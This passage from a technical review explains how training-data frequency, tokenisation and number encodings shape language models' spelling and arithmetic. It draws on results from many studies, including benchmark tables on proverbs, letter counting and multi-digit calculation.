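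Two further measurements support the forgetting explanation. When the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in bunches, up to 100 batches apart, models learned less, as expected if they forget between bunches. The researchers also compared the direction of each parameter adjustment with the direction that would improve the comparison task. Ordinary text had almost no effect along that direction in the billion-parameter model, but in the 20-million-parameter model it moved the relevant parameters at random and obscured the signal.

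A developer who wants a small model to have a particular skill can therefore make that skill more frequent in the data instead of enlarging the model. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be more efficient, though they did not compare the resources each approach requires. Increasing one rare skill from one example in a million to one in ten thousand displaces hardly any other text, but doing so for thousands of skills displaces much more, because the shares have to add up to 100%. The developer also has to know in advance which skills will matter, whereas a larger model picks up rare skills that nobody thought to include.

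This would explain why small models now come close to full marks on competition mathematics benchmarks while larger ones keep their lead in broad knowledge. Developers can add a great deal of mathematics to the training data, but broad knowledge consists of a vast number of rare facts. The connection is only plausible, because the artificial tasks take a single step and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The smaller models also failed at modular addition even when it appeared frequently in training, so frequency can't fully make up for smaller size.

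### When size hardly helps

Some skills may be so rare in the training text that even a larger model gains little. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) tested 14 open models on proverbs in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. The model reads a short modern story, such as one about a teacher who checks exam papers twice for misprints, and picks the fitting proverb from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The material came from native speakers' proverb collections, so the test does not depend on translated English questions.

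| Model | Arabic | Japanese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 30.0% | 28.0% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 50.6% | 55.0% | 30.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 70.1% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 44.7% | 38.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 65.5% | 77.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 67.4% | 89.0% | 30.7% |
| Aya, 8 billion | 44.4% | 62.0% | 25.1% |
| Aya, 35 billion | 54.5% | 80.0% | 25.0% |
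| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 53.5% | 76.0% | 25.4% |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion | 63.3% | 93.0% | 32.7% |

Larger models do much better in Arabic and Japanese. In Amharic, however, Qwen 3 gains only about one point from a nearly 19-fold increase in parameters, and the original Aya gains nothing. Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that the models don't know the language well enough for reasoning to matter. They play down an exception, Gemma 3, whose largest version scores 41.3% on 716 questions, too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck.

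A shortage of Amharic training text is the natural explanation, but the study did not measure how much Amharic any of the models had been trained on, or test whether adding more raised scores. A tokeniser that handles the Amharic script badly could produce the same result. Question quality seems to matter less. An automatic check flagged more than a third of the Amharic questions, but excluding them changed the top models' scores by at most 1.3 points. The Japanese test has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points on it mean little.

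### Do small models keep overtaking large ones?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made the broadest case against relying on size. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that improvements in training and data that need little compute have driven much of the progress. She points out that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, describes Hooker's chart of two years of public leaderboard entries, in which compact models repeatedly overtake larger predecessors.

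The pattern is real, but each pair compares a new small model with an old large one. These comparisons show that training improved, but not whether a larger model with the new training would have been better still. The proverb results include all the models needed to check. In Arabic, the newer Aya Expanse with 8 billion parameters scores 53.5%, almost matching the older Aya with 35 billion at 54.5%, as Hooker would predict. But Aya Expanse with 32 billion parameters scores 63.3%, so the larger of the two newer models is still better.

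Her Llama example also supports scaling data, because Meta made a small model strong partly by training it on an enormous amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues note that Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, which for the 8-billion-parameter version is close to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Hooker's argument is strongest as a warning against judging models by parameter count. The leading companies followed similar reasoning for a while and released models several times smaller than GPT-4, but Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gave reasons not to expect the shrinking to continue. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites reports that open models small enough to run on modest home computers now approach the best closed models of late 2025 as coding agents. A small model may soon be enough for a fixed task, though the companies at the frontier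 have meanwhile moved on to harder tasks.

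## What does a tokeniser hide from a model?

A tokeniser hides the letters of a word because the model receives only an index for each token, not its spelling. Enlarging the model or training it on more text doesn't change this input, though both can help the model learn spellings indirectly.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most developers build their tokenisers with some version of byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts from single characters and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a sample of text. It joins the most common pair into a new token, then repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size.

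Suppose the sample contains *berry* five times, *ferry* twice, *raw* six times and *stay* three times. At the start, the pairs e–r, r–r and r–y each occur seven times, more often than any other pair. In this example, ties go to the pair that appears first in the list of words.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | Words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 7 | b·er·r·y, f·er·r·y, r·a·w, s·t·a·y |
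| 2 | er + r | 7 | b·err·y, f·err·y, r·a·w, s·t·a·y |
| 3 | err + y | 7 | b·erry, f·erry, r·a·w, s·t·a·y |
| 4 | r + a | 6 | b·erry, f·erry, ra·w, s·t·a·y |
| 5 | ra + w | 6 | b·erry, f·erry, raw, s·t·a·y |
| 6 | b + erry | 5 | berry, f·erry, raw, s·t·a·y |
| 7 | s + t | 3 | berry, f·erry, raw, st·a·y |

The vocabulary now has nine original letters and seven merged pieces, 16 tokens in all. To split a new word, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order. *Strawberry* was not in the sample, but merges 1 to 3 produce "erry", merges 4 and 5 "raw", merge 6 "berry" and merge 7 "st". The result is st·raw·berry, which *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives as the typical split in real models.

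Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and many words have one token with a leading space and another without. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* lists the eight indices that GPT-4o receives for the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" A single index, 101830, represents " strawberry", including the space. Developers accept this loss of detail because a token covers about four characters on average, so the model has about a quarter as many positions to process.

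### How a model can still learn to spell

The vector that a model learns for token 101830 can contain information about the token's letters, although the index itself does not. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained small classifiers to tell from a token's vector whether the token contained a given letter. The classifiers did well, and they generally did better on vectors from larger models.

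Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the test with a fairer choice of tokens. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so they matched the lengths of the tokens with and without the letter, so that guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 scored 75.5%, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 84.0%. A small model they trained themselves scored 66.7% overall, but 62.3% on tokens of seven or more letters.

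Sato and Sasano then removed possible clues one at a time to find out where this knowledge comes from. One clue is the order of the merges. In the toy vocabulary, the token "raw" can never directly follow the token "e" within a word, because merge 1 would have joined the e to the r. A model that sees enough text could learn from such gaps which tokens begin with r. To test this, they replaced every letter in the training text at random, which destroyed all meaning and spelling patterns. Accuracy was still 58.2% with BPE, but 50.0% when each whole word was a token.

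English spelling is a stronger clue. Another model was trained with a tokeniser that cut words into groups of three letters, so *enterprise* became ent·erp·ris·e. For tokens at the start of a word, the classifier did no better than chance. For later tokens it reached 80.3%, because the letters before a token limit which letters can follow. Grammar also helps, since many past-tense verbs end in "ed" and many plurals in "s".

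Knowing that a word probably contains an r is much less informative than knowing that it contains three. The classifiers did not test letter counts or positions, which a letter-counting question requires.

### Same string, different tokens

If tokenisation causes counting errors, a model should count better when the same letters are separate tokens. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested this in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, using random strings of a's and b's. They couldn't replace a commercial model's tokeniser, so they added spaces, commas or quotation marks to change how it split the strings. They also told the model to keep a running count in writing and disabled its tools. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy at counting the a's in 1,000 strings of each length.

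| How the string is written | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| abbab | 45.7% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| a b b a b | 58.4% | 24.9% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a, b | 55.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a", "b" | 96.8% | 81.6% | 56.1% |

Only the last format gives each letter its own token. With spaces or commas alone, the tokeniser often attaches the separator to the letter.

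Written working helped much more when each letter had its own token. In the quoted format, it raised accuracy on the longest strings from 7.9% to 56.1%. In the unbroken format, it raised accuracy on the shortest strings from 30.1% to 45.7%, but lowered it on the longest from 6.4% to 2.0%. All the errors on unbroken strings were undercounts, as one would expect if the model missed some of the a's inside tokens such as "abaa".

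Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better but showed a similar pattern, scoring 50.6% on the longest unbroken strings and 91.4% with commas. With quotation marks it scored 87.3%, perhaps because they made the working longer. A 2025 follow-up extended the approach to arithmetic and symbolic tasks and found that input with well-separated units could let GPT-4o mini outperform the larger o1.

Tests on random strings probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary words. "Abaa" is rare in text, so a model has had little chance to learn its letters, while "berry" is common. Other researchers doubt that tokenisation is the main cause of miscounting. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested several common explanations on real words, rejected them, and found that prompting the model to reason helped most. *CharBench* (2025) tested models on counting letters and finding their positions, and they averaged 50.3%.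 It treats the effect of tokenisation as unsettled. The two views are compatible if models partly know how common words are spelled but don't use that knowledge unless they write out the spelling.

### Why spelling comes late in training

People rarely write down how a word is spelled, because any reader can see it. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) compare this in *The Strawberry Problem* to common-sense facts that nobody bothers to state. To see how long models take to learn spellings from sparse evidence, they trained small models on 12 character tasks, such as removing a letter or reversing each word, and 7 tasks that needed only whole words.

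The words were random strings of equal length, each with its own token. When a task changed a word, the altered version appeared as single letters, so the model could gradually connect tokens with letters. Accuracy on the character tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. The table shows the training step at which the rise began for four-letter words.

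| Parameters | 8,192 words | 16,384 words | 8,192 words, letters visible | 16,384 words, letters visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | not by 750,000 | not by 750,000 | 77,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |

In the last two columns, the model had an extra component of about a million parameters that gave it access to the letters in each token. A 10-million-parameter model with this component learned the tasks about as early as a 150-million-parameter model without it. Scaling therefore helped with spelling, but it took 15 times the parameters to match a small change to the input.

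Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with a theory of how networks become connected. The model learns individual links between tokens and letters, and once it has enough of them it can generalise to the rest. The theory predicts that the delay grows with the square root of vocabulary size times word length. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the delay by 1.41. In the table, the delay grows by a factor of 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the largest model.

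The basic model never learned the character tasks with Wikipedia sentences and the real tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. But it had only 10 million parameters, and commercial models learn from far more text, including dictionaries, spelling lessons and typing errors. The experiment is better evidence that spelling is slow to learn than that large models can't learn it.

### Different tokens, same word

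A tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, but a model can generate that text as several different token sequences. In the toy vocabulary, *berry* could be the single token "berry", or b·erry, b·err·y, b·er·r·y or b·e·r·r·y. All five look the same on screen, but the model processes them as different sequences of vectors.

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, argue that models can therefore mistake a change of tokens for a change of words. They took news articles of 100 to 600 words, put brackets round 5% of the words (leaving out very common ones such as "the"), and told models to replace the bracketed words and leave everything else alone. The models were open ones from four families, with between 270 million and 30 billion parameters. Across more than 11,000 attempts, the researchers sorted the results into three groups:

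- The model wrote a different word, such as "receive" for "get".
- It repeated the word with the same tokens.
- It repeated the word with different tokens, which they call a phantom edit.

In one example of a phantom edit, "unbelievable" goes in as one token and comes out as three (un·bel·ievable). Others split an acronym ("HIV" into H·IV), separated a plural "s", or moved a space or line break. Of the phantom edits examined from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 72.2% replaced one token with one other token. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute these replacements mainly to words that have separate tokens with and without a leading space. About 20% of the edits examined used more tokens than the original, and 2.3% used fewer.

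Phantom edits occurred at every model size, and in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families some larger models replaced no more words than smaller ones. When the researchers blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, the rate of such edits fell to between 0% and 5% of attempts, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. They conclude that the models could already find suitable replacements, and that the tokeniser causes part of the apparent weakness in reasoning.

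The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A bracket directly before a word can change whether the word's token includes a space. A model that ignored the instruction and copied the word without its brackets could therefore produce a phantom edit without mistaking the repeated word for a new one. Blocking the tokens also makes the word harder to repeat, which would push a model towards a synonym whatever had caused the repetition. Replacing a word also takes little reasoning. Ayoobi and colleagues propose that future work test reasoning more directly by giving a model the same problem in different token sequences and checking whether its arithmetic or chain of thought changes.

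If the problem is real, developers may be able to reduce it in training. *StochasTok* splits the same text in varied ways during pretraining, so a model would see many token sequences for the same word. Models trained this way learn more about spelling.

### The tokeniser also sets the task

All of this work looks mainly at how tokenisation affects what the model receives. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that it also determines what the model has to produce in one pass, and so what training rewards.

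Their example is 347 + 231 = 578. A model that writes whole numbers as single tokens must work out 578 in one pass, and training treats the answer as one choice among a thousand. A model that writes one digit at a time chooses among ten digits three times and gets separate feedback on each choice, so only this model learns which digits were wrong. A random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being completely right in either case.

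To separate the tokeniser's two roles, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit addition with every combination of input and output. They wrote the digits in reverse, units first, so that carrying never required looking ahead. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best saved versions of each model.

| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
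| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Whole | Digits | 98.6% |
| Digits | Whole | 98.9% |
| Whole | Whole | 85.3% |

Across ten training runs from different random starts, models with the same kind of output had similar learning curves, whatever the form of the question. Models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote whole numbers did not. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that output matters most. However, among the best models that wrote whole numbers, splitting the question into digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%. The form of the input can therefore still affect how accurate a model becomes, although the form of the output seems to determine how reliably it learns.

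The output format also affected what the models computed internally. At the equals sign, the researchers could read all three digits of the answer from the last layer of the whole-number models. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit worked ahead only as far as the current digit required. The researchers could read the next digit from these models, but their accuracy on the others was close to chance. When they restored the normal order of digits, so that the first digit could depend on a carry from later ones, some information about the later digits appeared.

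The same argument may help explain why spelling is hard to learn. A model that writes "berry" as one token gets no separate feedback on its letters. Baeumel and colleagues expect their account to extend to words, dates and code, but they tested it only on addition and only with ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning and writing out intermediate steps both change what a model must work out in one pass.

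Their finding also affects comparisons between models. Of 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, only 11 stated how the models tokenised numbers, and 83 compared models that tokenised numbers differently without mentioning the difference. Some of the gaps those papers attribute to reasoning may reflect differences in the training task.

### Spelling the word out first

A model that can think at length can get around the tokeniser by writing a word as separate letters, each with its own token, and then working on those. Zhang and colleagues separated the letters for GPT-4o mini by adding quotation marks. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested models on 1,700 practical problems that need exact characters but little logic, and found that reasoning models spell words out this way without being told to. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are useful to compare because R1 is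 V3 with reasoning training.

| Task | V3 | R1 | GPT-5 | Tokens, V3 | Tokens, R1 | Tokens, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 100% | 21 | 2,102 | 1,011 |
| Masking digits in phone and card numbers | 54% | 96% | 98% | 241 | 3,216 | 2,579 |
| Finding diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 94% | 2,213 | 13,801 | 11,618 |
| Writing and reading ciphers | 30% | 43% | 40% | 814 | 14,971 | 10,103 |
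| Lining up the columns of a table | 41% | 24% | 36% | 425 | 15,281 | 9,981 |

(The token counts for keystrokes and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, also cover an easier version of each task.)

On the first three tasks, the tokeniser increases the computation a reasoning model needs more than it reduces the model's accuracy. R1 solved nearly all the keystroke problems that V3 failed, but wrote a hundred times as many tokens. That accuracy depends on the extra tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini found 97% of the Gomoku diagonals at its high reasoning setting and 42% at its low one, where it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

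Thinking didn't solve the last two tasks. In the cipher problems, R1's and GPT-5's answers were on average 96% similar to the correct text, so the models got most characters right but often made a mistake somewhere. Table columns require the model to know the exact width of everything it writes, and R1 did worse than V3 despite using 36 times as many tokens. R1 also sometimes repeated the same reasoning, using more than 12,000 tokens to split up one simple row of a game board.

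Small models benefit much less. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning did worse than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size on most tasks. On maps from the puzzle game Sokoban, it scored 11% using about 2,800 tokens, while the ordinary model scored 29% using 41. Spelling a word out doesn't guarantee a correct count. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* quotes an ordinary model that spelled S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly and then counted two R's.

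The strawberry question has become a poor test. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), leading models now answer it correctly when asked directly, but there are signs developers trained them on it. In November 2025, small variations still produced wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. An extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis led Gemini to answer incorrectly, and made-up or misspelled words also caused errors. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors happen, and the leading models of late 2026 may make fewer of them.

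## Does writing numbers differently make models calculate better?

Models add long numbers more accurately when the tokens line up by place value. Take 5678901 + 4321099 = 10000000. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes can start from either end:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 567·890·1 | 5·678·901 |
| Second number | 432·109·9 | 4·321·099 |
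| Answer | 100·000·00 | 10·000·000 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer depends only on the two groups in the same position and a possible carry. In 5,678,901 + 4,321,099, for example, 901 + 099 gives 000 and carries 1, 678 + 321 + 1 gives 000 and carries 1, and 5 + 4 + 1 gives 10.

With grouping from the left, the columns don't match because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added. The second group of the answer covers the ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds. In the first number, those digits are the 7 at the end of "567" and the 8 and 9 at the start of "890". The model therefore has to combine parts of two tokens from each number, and the carries cross token boundaries in different places. Even with grouping from the right, the model writes the answer from the left, so it needs to know the carries before it starts.

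### Commas and the fourth digit

The best-known test of digit grouping is now dated, because it used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' tokeniser had a token for every string of one, two or three digits and grouped the digits of long numbers in threes from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, couldn't change the tokeniser, so they wrote numbers with commas (8,302,080), which forces grouping from the right. They gave the models 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each after eight solved examples. The commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

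Singh and Strouse tested whether commas help because they are familiar or because the extra tokens give the model more computation. Unfamiliar separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces.

They then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems. With grouping from the left, it solved 94% of the problems whose answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, but only 8.25% of those whose answer was longer. When it failed, it almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first in the second token, where the misalignment begins. Among the other problems, the number of carries made no clear difference, so GPT-3.5 was not just failing on harder sums.

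When the examples prompted GPT-3.5 to repeat the question with commas in the numbers before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped less.

The gap between the two groupings shrank in GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume was a smaller model. Scale may therefore partly compensate for a bad grouping, though OpenAI has not published these models' sizes.

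Giving every digit its own token avoids the alignment problem. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, early Llama models and Qwen among the models that do this, and cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently improved arithmetic. However, long numbers then take up to three times as many tokens.

### Marking the place of each digit

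Even with one token per digit, a model has to work out which digits are units and which are hundreds. Abacus embeddings, from 2024, supply this information directly. The numbers are in reverse, units first, and each digit's vector is the sum of two parts:

vector = digit vector + place vector(β + i − 1)

Here i is the digit's place, with 1 for units, 2 for tens and so on. Digits with the same place value get the same place vector, so the model can match them up, as a child does when writing a sum in columns.

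During training, the offset β is a random number from 1 to 100, the same for every number in a batch. When the model is in use, β is 1. A model trained on 20-digit numbers would otherwise never learn a place vector for the fiftieth digit, but the random offset lets it learn vectors for about 120 places.

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained small models for one day on a single graphics card, using numbers of at most 20 digits. They then tested the models on additions with longer numbers, up to 100 digits. A standard architecture with vectors marking each digit's place in its number averaged 92.9% accuracy, and a version that also ran the same layers more than once reached 99.1%. Earlier methods had worked on numbers up to 2.5 times as long as those in training, while this one worked on numbers up to six times as long.

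The benefit was narrower on other tasks. In multiplication, the models were almost perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, the lengths they had trained on. For sorting, McLeish and colleagues trained models on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, accuracy was 69% with place vectors and 55% with FIRE, an existing way of encoding position. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, accuracy was 10% with place vectors and 21% with FIRE. Place vectors help a model align digits, but they don't help it keep track of the items in a list. McLeish and colleagues did not test any tasks in ordinary language.

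### A number as a length or a set of angles

Other researchers give each number a single token, however many digits it has. The oldest of these methods discussed here is xVal, from 2023. It has one learned vector v for all numbers and multiplies it by the value:

vector(x) = x × v

Numbers that are close in value therefore get vectors that are close together, which ordinary tokenization doesn't guarantee. To write a number, the model produces a special number token, and a separate output component supplies the value.

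In *xVal*, Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023) designed the method for scientific measurements. In one test, models predicted the next temperature at 60 to 90 weather stations. xVal had an average squared error of 0.0043, compared with 0.0045 for the best alternative, which took about twice as long to train, and 0.052 for one that used three-digit tokens. When the true value was close to 1, some of the models with several tokens per number sometimes predicted 0.1, because they had combined the most common digits in the data with the most common exponent.

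xVal encodes a number in the length of a vector, so the vectors for 1250 and 1251 differ in length by less than a tenth of a percent. An encoding like this can work for temperatures but fail for exact sums. Models also rescale their vectors between layers, which can erase differences in length, so xVal first has to scale all values to between −5 and 5.

FoNE, from 2025, uses angles instead of length. Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *FoNE*, encode a number x with a pair of values for each of several periods T (10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with smaller periods for decimals):

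φ(x, T) = [cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)]

Each pair works like the hand of a clock. For 386, the hand with period 10 is six tenths of the way round, which gives the last digit. The hand with period 100 is 86 hundredths of the way round, and the hand with period 1,000 is 386 thousandths. The slowest hand would in principle be enough to identify the number, but it barely moves between 386 and 387, so the faster hands are needed to make each digit easy to read.

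Addition is easy in this form because the angles add. For 386 + 864, the fastest hand moves six tenths of a turn and then another four, ending at 0, the last digit of 1250. The other hands work the same way, with no separate step for carrying. Zhou and colleagues found that a model with 38 million parameters that used FoNE beat a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters at addition, subtraction and multiplication. On additions of six-digit decimals, FoNE needed 64 times less training data than ordinary tokens to reach 99% accuracy.

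The idea came from patterns that models learn without help. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found similar waves in the number tokens of GPT-2 XL. Models trained from scratch added less accurately until the researchers gave them the number vectors of a pretrained model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in several kinds of network, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. But these waves don't guarantee that a model can read a number's last digit from its vector, because that also depends on how much other variation the vectors contain.

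### Numbers as computers store them

Multiplication has no shortcut like adding angles. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, prove that a network using FoNE's angles has to recover the digits, multiply them and then convert the product back into angles. They proposed an alternative in October 2025 called BitTokens, based on the standard 64-bit format in which computers store decimal numbers:

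x = (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

The sign s takes one bit, the exponent E takes 11 and the fraction f takes 52. Each bit becomes one entry in the number's vector, as +1 or −1. Multiplying two numbers in this format means adding the exponents and multiplying the remaining parts. For example, 24 is 1.5 × 2^4 and 36 is 1.125 × 2^5, so their product is 1.6875 × 2^9, or 864.

Kreitner and colleagues compared five ways of encoding numbers in models with 117 million parameters. They trained the models on comparison, sorting, arithmetic and ordinary text together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers and the average number of tokens in a multiplication question and its answer combined.

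| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 31.5 |
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 49.7 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 8.3 |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 7.9 |

Zhou and colleagues tested FoNE on products of three- and four-digit whole numbers. The numbers here are longer, and FoNE multiplies them poorly because of the weakness that the proof describes, so the two results don't contradict each other.

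BitTokens' lead depends on how the model is trained. Kreitner and colleagues gave the models easy multiplications and divisions first and harder ones later. When they dropped this ordering, BitTokens' share of correct leading digits in products fell from 99% to 39%, below the 48% for single digits. When a model trained on multiplication alone, single digits reached 96%, close to BitTokens' 99%. So a model can learn long multiplication from ordinary digits with enough training.

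The division result is also partly due to ordinary software, which computes 1/x before the model sees the problem. The encoding includes the bits of 1/x alongside those of x, so part of the division is already done. Without the bits of 1/x, the share of correct leading digits in division fell from almost 100% to 35%.

When averaging short lists, models using either kind of ordinary digit token got over 96% of leading digits correct, compared with 53% for BitTokens. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that writing an answer digit by digit lets a model spread the calculation over several passes, while a single-token answer must be computed in one.

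*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces failures in multiplication to long-range dependencies, which may be a bigger obstacle than encoding. A digit in the middle of a product depends on many pairs of digits that are far apart. A model that learned to multiply represented digits internally in a wave pattern that was missing from a model that failed. Better training can therefore produce a good representation without changing the input.

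### What one multiplication costs a large model

Kreitner and colleagues also tested eight large models from 2025, with 500 problems for each task, and told them not to use a calculator. They could not verify that the proprietary models obeyed, so those scores are upper limits. Almost all the models found the largest or smallest number in a list and sorted lists nearly perfectly, even without thinking. Exact calculation was much harder:

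| Model | Thinking | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | high | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | none | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | on | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | high | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 11,901 |
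| GPT OSS 120B | high | 89.4% | 87.2% | 45.4% | 1,820 |

Kreitner and colleagues report that a single hard calculation takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 averaged 28,086 on powers and roots. Long working is not surprising, since multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit products before any adding. But GPT OSS, an open model from OpenAI, used about a fifth as many tokens as GPT-5 on multiplication and still got 87% right, so training can shorten the working without a new encoding.

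The results also suggest that single-digit tokens are not enough to make a model good at multiplication. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash use them, yet with full thinking they were the two weakest models at multiplication. The models differ in many other ways, so this shows only that other differences can matter more, not that single-digit tokens are harmful.

### What thinking repaired, and what it did not

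Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested the later models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. Ni separates knowing what quantity a numeral stands for from carrying out a procedure such as addition. A model needs the first ability to compare numbers or turn a fraction into a decimal. The Number Cookbook benchmark tests both abilities in 44 combinations of task and number format, without putting the problems in a story.

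Ni tested Gemini 3 with minimal and high thinking. On numbers longer than the benchmark's familiar range, high thinking raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% but used 21 times as many tokens. Accuracy rose by 29 points on tasks that required a procedure and by 9 points on tasks that required understanding a numeral. On numbers of familiar length, high thinking lowered overall accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%, apparently because the longer working gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

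Ni concludes that thinking provides working memory for carries and columns. GPT-3.5 could rewrite a badly grouped sum with commas and then solve it, so Ni goes too far in also concluding that thinking can't correct the way a number enters the model. The smaller gain in understanding numerals may partly reflect less room for improvement, because all the models were already better at this than at carrying out procedures.

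The order of the models changed from one benchmark to another:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Cookbook, familiar lengths | 76.6% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Number Cookbook, longer numbers | 40.2% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| NumericBench, plain arithmetic | 84.2% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| NumericBench, arithmetic in context | 84.8% | 73.2% | 77.2% | 77.0% |
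| GSM-Symbolic, word problems | 96.8% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 78.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic, with an added clause | 94.3% | 85.5% | 10.5% | 56.3% |

GPT-5.4 was the weakest on the Number Cookbook and the strongest on the other two. Ni's explanation is that prose also requires a model to find the relevant quantities and decide what to do with them, and that GPT-5.4 is better at this.

This is plausible for the word problems, but the NumericBench scores don't fit it well. GPT-5.4 leads on that benchmark even in plain arithmetic, and adding context changes no model's score by more than about two points. NumericBench's arithmetic is limited to six-digit whole numbers and three decimal places, while the Number Cookbook also includes fractions, scientific notation and counting digits. These differences probably explain some of the change in ranking.

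The lowest word-problem scores are also suspicious. GSM-Symbolic uses GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed, and leading models solve more than 95% of GSM8K. Gemini 3 may have scored only 26% because it answered without written working, or because the scoring program missed answers in an unexpected format. Claude did better on problems with an extra clause, which should have made them harder. The table is good evidence that one arithmetic benchmark can't substitute for another, but weaker evidence about why the scores differ.

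Ni also attributes some differences between models to their tokenisers. For example, Claude could compare much longer decimals than the other models, while Gemini was best at counting digits. But developers don't always publish how their tokenisers treat numbers, so Baeumel and colleagues left proprietary models unclassified.

### Would better encodings help with word problems?

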